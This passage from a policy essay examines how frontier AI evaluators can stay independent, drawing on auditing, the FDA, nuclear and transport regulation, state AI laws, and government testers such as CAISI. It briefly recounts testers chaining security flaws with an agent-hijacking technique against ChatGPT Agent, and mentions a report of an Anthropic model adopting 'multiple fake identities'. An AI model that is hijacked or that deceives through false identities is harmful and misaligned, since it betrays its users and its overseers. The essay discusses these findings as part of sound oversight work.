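Inspections also work only if the auditor doesn't know what the inspectors will look at. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, obtained the board's confidential lists of audits to inspect, with help from current and former board employees. They used the lists to improve the paperwork on those audits. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The colleges in Gujarat might have had similar leaks if the experiment had lasted twenty years.

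A licensing body is also exposed to political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and given its work to the SEC, but the Senate left that part out.

### Who assigns them

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank or other regulated firm to have an outside expert, called a skilled person, review it. Either the regulator appoints the expert or the firm does, with the regulator's approval, and the firm pays. The regulator can therefore get an expert opinion without employing every kind of expert. But an expert whom the firm appoints may hope to work for it again. The regulator usually orders a review because it already has concerns, so the system is less likely to find problems that nobody suspects.

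Congress came close to a stronger rule for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a plan by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. A new board, with investors in the majority, would have chosen which agency gave each complex security its first rating. A bank could still have bought more ratings, but investors could have compared them with one from an agency the bank hadn't picked.

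The final law required the SEC to study the idea first. Its staff published a report in 2012, and the commission held a public discussion in 2013 but never adopted the plan. Opponents said that rating agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government guarantee.

The first of these objections depends on how the board would have assigned the work. A pure lottery doesn't reward good work, so the Senate's plan let the board consider past accuracy. Evaluators of rare AI catastrophes build up almost no record of accuracy, so a body assigning them work would have much less evidence for choosing among them.

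### Who pays

An evaluator can take money from companies without giving them control over its work. Publicly traded American companies must pay a yearly fee to the accounting oversight board, and the SEC approves the board's budget. A company can't reduce its fee by complaining about an inspection. But these fees fund the supervision of auditors, and each company still pays for its own audit.

Since 1992, drug makers have paid the FDA to review their products, and their fees now cover most of the cost of reviewing new drugs. No company can take its application to a more lenient American regulator, so the fees don't encourage the shopping around that spoiled credit ratings. But the fees have given the industry some influence over how the agency works. Congress has to renew them every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates performance goals with the companies, including deadlines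 for decisions.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors reported in 2008 that the FDA approved many drugs shortly before a deadline, and that these drugs later had more safety problems than others. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the danger came from the deadline attached to the fee, since the fee was the same whatever the agency decided.

Voluntary funding is a weaker safeguard. Meta pays for the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions on what users may post, through a trust that it can't revoke. The trust started with $130 million for six years. Meta can't dismiss a board member without the trustees' consent, but as Kalkar and colleagues point out, the board needs further money from Meta to continue.

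### Who sees the findings and who settles disputes

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers, who often want opposite answers. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, independently of each other and of the sponsors.

The institute has also handled a dispute over confidential data. In 1993 Harvard researchers reported that people in American cities with more fine dust in the air died earlier. Industry groups demanded the data, but the researchers refused because they had promised participants confidentiality. They let the institute appoint an outside team, which checked the records, tried other methods and largely confirmed the result in 2000. This gave critics an independent check without making private medical information public.

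A similar team could inspect the evidence that AI developers remove from evaluators' reports. But the reanalysis came out three years after the EPA set its limit on fine dust, and few AI models stay at the frontier for that long. The institute also relies on money that its sponsors could withdraw, and nobody is required to act on its findings.

### A compulsory pooled fund

Kalkar and colleagues combine several of these models in a proposal for independent verification organisations (IVOs). A public or private licensing body would approve each IVO for particular kinds of work, so approval to evaluate classroom tutors wouldn't automatically cover hacking tools. A fund administrator, housed in the licensing body but governed separately, would collect the money, assign the work and pay for it.

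Suppose lawmakers have decided that a new model needs an evaluation of its hacking ability. It would go roughly like this:

1. The developer pays a compulsory fee in advance, on a scale that depends on how much work its models require.
2. Licensed IVOs submit plans that name the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need.
3. A committee with fixed terms rejects inadequate plans and compares prices only among the rest. If several IVOs qualify, it can rotate the work between them.
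4. The developer can object that an IVO has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but can't ask for a different one because it expects a better result.
5. If the developer refuses to hand over some evidence, it has to propose an alternative. An arbitration authority decides, and its decision is binding.
6. The IVO reports what passed, what failed and what it couldn't assess. The developer can fix problems and have them retested.
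7. If the developer disputes a finding, the administrator asks other IVOs to examine it and pays them from a reserve.

The fund would pay the IVO at agreed stages, such as when it finished collecting data, and only if it had followed its plan or justified any changes to it. An IVO could not earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The reserve would also pay for repeating evaluations, which neither the developer nor the original evaluator could block. Other parts of the fund would pay for developing methods, helping new evaluators start up, publishing combined results and running the system.

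The developer and the licensing body would get the full report. A regulator or court would get it when something needed correcting. The public would get a statement of what the IVO examined, the overall result and its limits. Standards bodies and policymakers would see anonymous results pooled from many evaluations.

This design would stop a developer from rewarding an evaluator for leniency, which no credit rating reform managed to do. But it differs from the Gujarat experiment, in which researchers assigned auditors at random and fixed the price. IVOs would bid for work, and a bidder can save money by promising a less thorough evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues try to prevent this by having bids judged on quality before price. The licensing body would also inspect a mix of random, high-stakes and disputed evaluations and use the results when assigning later work.

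They propose no bonus for accuracy, which is probably sensible because a bonus needs an agreed right answer to compare with. The fund could still plant known flaws in a test version of a model and see which evaluators find them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar test for individual evaluators, modeled on forensic laboratories, where staff can receive practice cases without knowing which ones they are.

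A weakness of the proposal is that a single licensing body would approve evaluators, check their work and house the fund that pays them. Separate governance for the fund would help, but a hostile government could take over both the fund and the licensing body at once. Policymakers would also normally see only pooled results, so a legislator considering a law about one company's models might know little more than the public does.

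### What the states have enacted

No state has adopted anything like the fund. The table compares the two largest state schemes with the Gujarat experiment and the proposal.

| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Kalkar and colleagues' fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is evaluation compulsory? | Yes | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | Yes, where lawmakers judge the risk high enough |
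| Who approves evaluators? | State regulator | Nobody in advance | State agency | Licensing body |
| Who chooses one for the company? | Researchers, at random | The developer | The company | A committee |
| Who pays? | Central fund | The developer | The company | Compulsory fund |
| Who gets the report? | Factory and regulator | Developer; officials and the public get a redacted copy | The company | Company and licensing body; others get parts |

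Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe it as the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Levi and colleagues mention no penalties for careless auditors.

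The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the bill the governor signed, would bar the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other and bar fees that depend on the audit's result. The text doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude a consulting firm that sells the developer's products. The auditor would see unredacted documents, but the developer could require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and could restrict note-taking. The developer would then redact the audit report before sending it to the state, so officials could see no more than the public does.

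The auditor will mainly check whether the developer has complied with the law, which largely means following its own safety framework. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes this as confirming compliance with the companies' own standards. Auditors can do this now, without waiting for better tests of dangerous abilities, but a developer with a lax framework could pass every year.

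Illinois already has one piece of a pooled fund, since the state can charge large frontier developers a shared fee to cover the cost of running the law. Legislators could extend the fee to pay for the audits and let the state choose the auditors. This need not raise the developers' total costs much.

California has regulated outside evaluators without requiring companies to hire one. It enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for removing them. A company can pay its IVO "at reasonable market rates" as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework".

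The version that passed is weaker than an earlier one, but safer in one respect. Under the earlier bill, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies would have certified models, and courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Certification would have been very valuable to developers, who could still choose which body gave it. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it.

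Starting in 2029, the second law, AB 1405, bans unregistered people from selling audits of compliance with state AI law. It also bars auditors from taking on work if they have an interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An early version would have stopped auditors from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law only stops them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer can therefore apply as soon as the audit ends, and because AI companies pay well, that auditor has a strong reason to please the developer.

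Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, is a smaller experiment. It lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs for a pilot, and the state sets the standards they apply. This improves on Illinois, where developers write much of their own standard. But companies join voluntarily, so those with the most to hide can stay out.

### The federal bills

Two federal proposals would require more, but according to Kalkar and colleagues, neither had become law as of October 2026. Under the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers every six months. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would also require audits twice a year, and CAISI, the federal testing office, would license the IVOs. The draft would also override some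 state AI laws.

The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. The argument is that a small nonprofit can't risk a billion-dollar claim from a developer whose launch it has delayed, or from the victims of an attack it failed to foresee. But while companies hire their own evaluators, fear of being sued is one of the few things that discourage them from being lenient. Immunity would be easier to defend if someone other than the developer assigned the work. A narrower rule could protect evaluators from lawsuits by the developers they criticise but leave them liable to the public for gross carelessness.

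Both proposals also focus on catastrophe, which Kalkar and colleagues object to. A federal system only for catastrophic risks could occupy most qualified evaluators before anyone looked at everyday products.

### Finding people who can do the work

The most practical objection to assigned evaluators is that there are too few of them. Kalkar and colleagues say that the pool is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors. A law that required many evaluations next year might lead to hurried work or let large consulting firms take over the market. The shortage is a good reason to start with a few developers and a few questions, but not to let developers choose their evaluators. An evaluation takes as much time whoever assigns the evaluator, and if developers chose, competition for the best evaluators would favour the richest companies.

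Rules on independence make the shortage of evaluators worse. A 12-month ban on moving to the audited company would deter some skilled people. A ban on evaluators who own shares in a developer, or whose immediate family members do, would exclude many former employees. A state could pay evaluators more to make up for these limits. Gujarat's fund paid nearly twice the market rate, and more firms volunteered than it needed.

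Evaluators paid from a fund can still share the developers' friends and opinions. Kalkar and colleagues admit that nobody has a good test for political or ideological bias, and they call for research. The experiment in Gujarat suggests a partial remedy, since the people who repeated the readings came from engineering colleges that never competed for the same factories' business. People with different training and beliefs, such as academic security researchers who are skeptical of catastrophic risk, could likewise give a second opinion on AI evaluations. If they agreed with an evaluator who fears catastrophe, readers would have more reason to trust the conclusion.

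The evaluators' methods are a harder problem than their friendships. According to Citizen Portal's summary of a hearing on AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because the field lacks objective standards, and said that registering auditors without them would create distrust. She has a point, because a licence suggests competence and no one can certify competence at a task that nobody knows how to do. The chamber also has a financial interest in the bill, since its members would pay for the audits.

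Kalkar and colleagues answer that lawmakers should separate what evaluators can already check from what they can't, and add requirements as methods improve. Evaluators can establish today whether a developer ran the tests it described, on the version it released, and reported all the results. They can be far less certain whether a model could help cause a pandemic, and may have to report that the evidence is insufficient. Immature methods also strengthen the case against letting developers choose their evaluators, because they give developers more to gain from looking for a lenient one.

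### Secrecy, speed and cost

Developers worry that any outsider with access to a model's weights or training methods could leak or steal them. This concern is legitimate, and assigning evaluators makes it more serious because the developer can't pick people it already trusts. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the licensing body check evaluators' security and that sensitive material stay in controlled rooms or computer systems. Under their proposal, an IVO that mishandled secrets could lose its licence, but they concede that nobody has established how much protection is enough.

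Delay may be the more serious problem. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between a leading developer's model releases, and bids, objections and arbitration could easily take longer. The developer would then have to either lose sales by holding the model back or release it weeks before the evaluation is finished. Assigning each developer an evaluator for two or three years would avoid repeating the selection for every model. The licensing body could then rotate evaluators among developers between terms and use the reserve to repeat some of their work.

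Cost is a weak objection for the largest companies. Suppose six developers each release six models a year and each evaluation costs $5 million. The 36 evaluations would cost $180 million, and repeating a fifth of them would bring the total to about $216 million. That is roughly what Anthropic alone expects to invest each year through its partnership with Accenture. A flat fee would burden smaller companies, so the proposal has a sliding scale.

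The public cost of registering evaluators is also modest. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of that bill, estimated the state's cost at $5 million to $10 million a year.

### Capture of the licensing body

If developers can't choose their evaluator, they have more reason to influence whoever does. A developer that hires a lenient evaluator gets one favourable report, but if developers persuade a licensing body to accept weak methods, all of them benefit for years, even if every evaluator is honest.

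California's law gives AI companies a chance to influence the state agency's criteria, because the working groups that help set them must include engineers from competing AI companies, along with AI safety experts. The agency needs the engineers, because few other people know what a good test looks like. But the companies can afford to send someone to every meeting, as polluters did in Wagner's account of information capture, and rivals who disagree about much else may all prefer easy criteria. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give technical advice on the work that evaluators bid for, but not vote on which evaluator gets it. California could likewise let companies advise on its criteria but not vote on them, and publish what each company asked for.

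Supporters of assigned evaluation can fairly reply that a licensing body is easier to watch than dozens of private contracts. It has published criteria and a budget, and outsiders can compare its decisions over time. But outsiders will notice a lenient decision only if an independent party repeats some of the evaluations, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Neither Illinois nor California has provided for that.

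## Public bodies that assess risk

A government can test AI models itself instead of choosing evaluators for developers, using staff who sell nothing to the companies. Those staff still have secondary interests, such as pleasing a minister or helping a national industry grow. Regulators of chemicals, nuclear power and transport faced the same problem decades ago. Reformers proposed separating the people who measure a danger from those who decide what to do about it, or separating both from those who promote the industry.

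### The Red Book's distinction

Congress commissioned the study that became the Red Book to find out whether a separate institution should assess risks and leave regulators only the decisions. The American Industrial Health Council, a business group, favoured a central panel of scientists. In 1983, the National Research Council's committee advised against a separate institution because it feared that assessors there would lose touch with the regulators, delay their rules and work on different problems.

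The committee recommended instead that each agency maintain "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing a risk and choosing how to manage it, and publish a written assessment before deciding. An official might then conclude that a chemical causes about ten cancers a year and that banning it would still be too expensive. Voters can object to that trade-off, but if the official had quietly lowered the estimate to one cancer a year, the decision would have looked like a scientific finding.

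A frontier developer can follow the same rule. If it releases a dangerous model because a rival already sells a similar one, it can publish that reason without changing its estimate of the danger.

### Values inside the assessment

The committee knew that assessors can't avoid judgement. It identified dozens of points where science doesn't settle how to proceed, such as when assessors use the effect of a large dose on rats to predict the effect of a small dose on people. It wanted agencies to decide beforehand, in written guidelines, how to handle these cases.

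Critics argued that values enter even earlier, in the choice of how to measure risk. In American coal mines between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per million tons of coal fell while deaths per thousand miners rose, so whether mining became safer depended on the measure. Similarly, if an AI company halved the rate of dangerous answers per conversation while the number of conversations tripled, the total number of dangerous answers would rise by 50%.

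Values also affect how much evidence an assessor requires before calling something dangerous. Suppose the evidence puts the chance that a model could seriously help a bioterrorist at 20%. If missing a real danger is k times as bad as raising a false alarm, an assessor should raise the alarm when the chance exceeds

1 / (1 + k).

The assessor calls the model safe if k = 1, which sets the threshold at 50%, but dangerous if k = 9, which sets it at 10%. The philosopher Heather Douglas made this kind of argument in a 2000 article, using studies of dioxin, a pollutant released by paper mills and other sources. Different groups of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours, with the lowest count coming from a review sponsored by the paper industry.

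An assessor can avoid part of this problem by reporting the 20% and leaving the verdict to someone else. But that figure depends on earlier decisions, including how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability.

The National Research Council moved closer to the critics' position. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that the people affected by a decision should help frame the assessment from the start. *Science and Decisions* (2009) kept the conceptual distinction between assessment and management, but said assessors and managers should agree at the outset on which options to compare. Involving people this early makes assessments more useful, but it also lets interested parties influence the questions. A public record of who asked for which question would help outsiders notice that influence.

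For AI, Kalkar and colleagues draw a boundary similar to the Red Book's. They want lawmakers to decide which systems need independent evaluation, using criteria such as how severe and reversible the harm would be, and they don't want evaluators to decide which risks warrant regulation. The public may care less about this boundary. They cite a survey by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, in which 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to develop the rules for AI.

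### Splitting the Atomic Energy Commission

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Its regulators relied for much of their safety research on the division that developed reactors, and that division's leaders cared more about a new type of reactor than about the ones already on sale. Around 1970, small-scale tests raised doubts about whether emergency cooling water would reach an overheating core. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the government's scientists said the commission's rules on emergency cooling were inadequate.

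Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. It moved the regulators to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. This separated promotion from safety, but the new commission still both assessed risks and managed them.

The regulators gained their own research office and no longer had to promote reactors, but they kept their old habits. In 1975 the new commission published a large study, begun under the old one, whose summary compared the risk from reactors with the risk from meteorites. An outside panel found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that some of the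 old promotional philosophy still influenced the regulators.

Supporters of the nuclear industry argue that a regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power has a reason to be too cautious, because it gets blamed for accidents and seldom gets credit for cheap electricity. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. Critics of AI safety agencies could make the same complaint, which is fair if officials count only the harms of releasing a model.

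### Accident investigators who cannot make rules

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes and other transport accidents in the United States. Congress created the board in 1967 and placed it inside the Department of Transportation, which gave it money and administrative support. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft and runs air traffic control, so a crash investigation could easily end in criticism of the department. Congress passed a law in 1974 that made the board fully independent.

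This split comes closer to separating assessment from management. The board determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, and it can subpoena evidence. The transport department must reply to the recommendations but can reject them. After a cargo fire on an airliner in 1988, the board recommended fire detection and extinguishing systems in a common type of cargo hold. The FAA decided that their benefit did not justify the expense. In 1996 a fire in such a hold brought down ValuJet Flight 592, killing all 110 people on board. The FAA then required the systems.

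Independence did not save those passengers, but it left a public record of who had identified the danger and who had decided not to act on it. A single agency protecting its reputation would have been less likely to give the public that record.

The board also depends on the companies it investigates, because manufacturers and airlines know the aircraft best. They join its investigations and can help collect facts, but they do not write the analysis, and the board keeps their lawyers and insurers out. In a study published around 2000, RAND warned that even this arrangement created conflicts of interest. Still, the board has a legal right to the wreckage, which gives it an advantage over most government testers of AI, who lack a comparable right.

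### Who assesses AI for the public

Five public bodies do much of this work for AI, with very different powers:

| Body | Main task | Money | Power to obtain models | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Test frontier models and develop voluntary standards | $10 million to $15 million a year | None, so it relies on agreements | No model assessments since June 2026 |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | Study and test for the most serious risks | Roughly $80 million to $90 million a year | None, so it relies on agreements | Publishes research but withholds some details |
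| AI Office (European Union) | Enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and promote European AI | European Commission budget | Can demand documents and access, backed by fines | Must protect trade secrets |
| International AI Safety Report | Summarise the science for governments | Mainly the British government | None | Publishes the whole report |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Summarise the evidence each year | UN support and voluntary contributions | None | Publishes its reports |

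The Biden administration created CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Under President Trump, its task is to "collaborate with leading American AI developers" to protect businesses from security risks, according to NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*. TRAINS, a group with staff from several departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, runs the tests. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the news summary *US to evaluate upcoming models*.

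Sources differ on how much less funding CAISI has than its British counterpart, mainly because they count CAISI's money differently. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million, about an eighth of the British institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds half of a two-year $10 million loan to get $15 million, and says the British institute has almost six times as much. By either count, CAISI has far less to spend than Anthropic expects to put into its partnership with Accenture.

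The EU's AI Office is the only one of the five with a legal right to test a model. Under the AI Act's timetable, since August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A separate panel of up to 60 scientists can send a formal alert about a dangerous model to the office, which decides how to respond. This division of labour follows the Red Book fairly closely. But the office must also encourage European companies to build and use AI, whereas Congress separated promotion from regulation for nuclear power in 1974.

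The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel summarise evidence, but they do no testing of their own and don't tell governments which policy to adopt. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and about 100 experts write it with advice from people nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations. The UN General Assembly created the panel in 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. Both bodies can correct a company that misrepresents published research, but they have no means of getting test results that a developer keeps secret.

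### Rules on members' interests

The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does similar work and has had longer to develop rules. It adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after an outside review criticised it for having none. Its leaders, authors and review editors must disclose financial and professional interests that could affect their work. Someone with a conflict that can't be resolved may take part only if the panel needs that person's unique contribution and can manage the conflict.

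The IPCC policy distinguishes a conflict of interest from a point of view. A scientist who has argued for years that warming is dangerous does not have a conflict for that reason, and the panel handles strong views by choosing author teams with a balance of perspectives. By that standard, an author's shares in an AI developer would be a conflict. Bengio's public warnings about AI would not be, though they would be a reason to appoint sceptics alongside him.

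The AI bodies vary in how far they follow this example. CAISI's employees are subject to federal ethics law, which generally bars them from working on matters that affect their own finances, and British civil servants must declare relevant interests. The EU's 60 scientists must be independent of AI providers and declare their interests. The UN panel's members disclose theirs, and no more than two may share an employer or nationality, but the panel's founding resolution does not exclude people who work for AI companies. Employees of AI companies have commented on drafts of the International AI Safety Report, whose main safeguard is its authors' control over the text.

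A ban on company employees would exclude more of the relevant experts in AI than in climate science. Climate researchers have their own satellites and weather stations, whereas many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. An exception for unique contributions could therefore become the norm. A panel could limit the companies' influence by letting their staff explain evidence but not write the conclusions, much as the transport board does with aircraft makers.

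The IPCC's rules have two weaknesses. The IPCC keeps the disclosure forms confidential, so readers have to trust its judgement about them. Governments also approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which lets countries with an interest in oil bargain over the wording. The AI safety report instead gives its authors the final say.

### What government testers have found

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf, and found two new security flaws. OpenAI says its engineers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other defences would block the attack. CAISI's team combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent and got past those defences about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws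 within one business day.

In this case, a public tester added to a developer's data and also corrected its judgement. But OpenAI gave up little by accepting the correction, and doing so made the company look responsive. A finding that a model shouldn't go on sale would have strained the relationship more.

The British institute has added to developers' findings too. Transformer reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found nothing new, or it may have reported its findings to the companies privately. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) mentions another report by the institute, which showed an Anthropic model adopting "multiple fake identities".

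### Testing by permission

According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements with CAISI by May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the administration's directives. The administration did not disclose the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer may refuse a particular test or withdraw after a bad result. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department later removed the section on the three new agreements from its website.

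A government can sign an agreement in weeks, and companies may show more to testers they regard as partners. But a developer with something to hide can stay out, as with Connecticut's voluntary pilot, whereas a drug maker can't avoid the FDA.

The heads of the leading companies have proposed stronger bodies, which Axios compared in July 2026. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the FAA that could immediately block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a body like FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulator, with reviews that would start as voluntary and could later become compulsory. Altman wanted a US-led forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency to certify countries, companies and safety standards.

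Each of these bodies has a conflict of interest. The FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation until Congress changed its mandate after the ValuJet crash, and it still lets aircraft makers' employees do much of the work of approving aircraft. FINRA gets its funding from the industry it oversees. The International Atomic Energy Agency both promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons. A legislator who used any of them as a model would have to decide how much of its conflict to accept.

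### Staff who come from the companies

Public testers need people who know how frontier models work, and most people who do have worked for a developer. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment research on OpenAI's models. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, also came from OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, moved in the other direction, joining Anthropic in 2025.

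Staff at public bodies who have worked for AI developers, or may later join one, may go easy on former colleagues or future employers. They may also be harder to fool, because they know where a company would hide a weakness. Selling shares and waiting before joining a developer reduce the financial conflict but not the effect of friendships or shared assumptions, as is also true for private evaluators.

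These precautions may not satisfy politicians. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his Anthropic shares to direct CAISI in April 2026, but the White House removed him after four days. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that officials had raised concerns about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration over autonomous weapons.

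Burns's ties to Anthropic raised a legitimate question, since he was about to test its models. But he had already dealt with the financial interest, and officials could have kept him out of decisions about his former employer. Removing him also suggested to other staff that the administration's quarrels with a company could affect their jobs, which gives them a new secondary interest.

### Political direction

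CAISI's next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By then the administration had stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began to ask why. That month the White House also finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House didn't release it.

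By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and an acting director who also ran its parent institute. Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Supporters argue that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

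CAISI could use more influence. It had apparently tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government restricted them in June. Yet according to Transformer, the decision resulted from a contest among presidential advisers and business leaders, and the tests had little effect on it. The Red Book called for decision-makers to read an assessment and then weigh other considerations against it. In this case they seem to have largely ignored the assessment, and because CAISI published nothing, nobody outside could compare the decision with the evidence. CNN found little agreement in the White House about who was responsible for overseeing AI.

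If CAISI still published its findings, its reporting to the White House would be less worrying, because readers could check for signs of pressure. Without the findings, and with CAISI under political control, readers have little reason to trust a summary. Even legally independent bodies aren't fully protected from such pressure. In 2025 Trump dismissed members of both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the National Transportation Safety Board.

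In September the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that some former government evaluators, along with other experts and analysts, thought the AI companies were using their warnings to win public favour and to set the terms of their own safety rules. People who have tested models for a government know more than most critics about how companies behave when officials ask for access, but they may also prefer solutions that give public testers a larger role. Their view is informed testimony about the companies' aims, which the tests can't reveal.

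### Governments that want AI to succeed

The mission of the department that houses CAISI is to create conditions for economic growth. AI has been driving much of that growth, and the Associated Press notes that Trump has made deals with technology firms that tie the economy more closely to their success. In 2025 the government also took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel. An official who publishes an alarming result could therefore hurt the government's own plans. The White House has asked the president's council of science advisers for a separate report on AI's risks. The council's co-chair, David Sacks, has dismissed calls for an AI slowdown.

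Britain has a similar conflict. In February 2025 its government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and on the same day announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The department in charge of the institute also tries to attract AI companies to Britain. The institute has continued to report flaws in Anthropic's models, which is some evidence that the agreement hasn't silenced it.

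Members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and weapons experts, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. The Department of War wants to use AI in combat, and its testers might judge a model's refusal to help with weapons differently than a civilian agency would. A standalone agency would not be influenced by a department's other goals, but it would still depend on Congress for money and on the president for its leaders.

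The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before the House, would write CAISI's existing role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. According to Transformer, whose main funder also supports AI safety groups, this would help protect the centre from a hostile administration. The bill would make CAISI harder to abolish, but an administration could still keep its findings secret. A duty to publish each assessment by a fixed date, with redactions only for security and trade secrets, would address this more directly.
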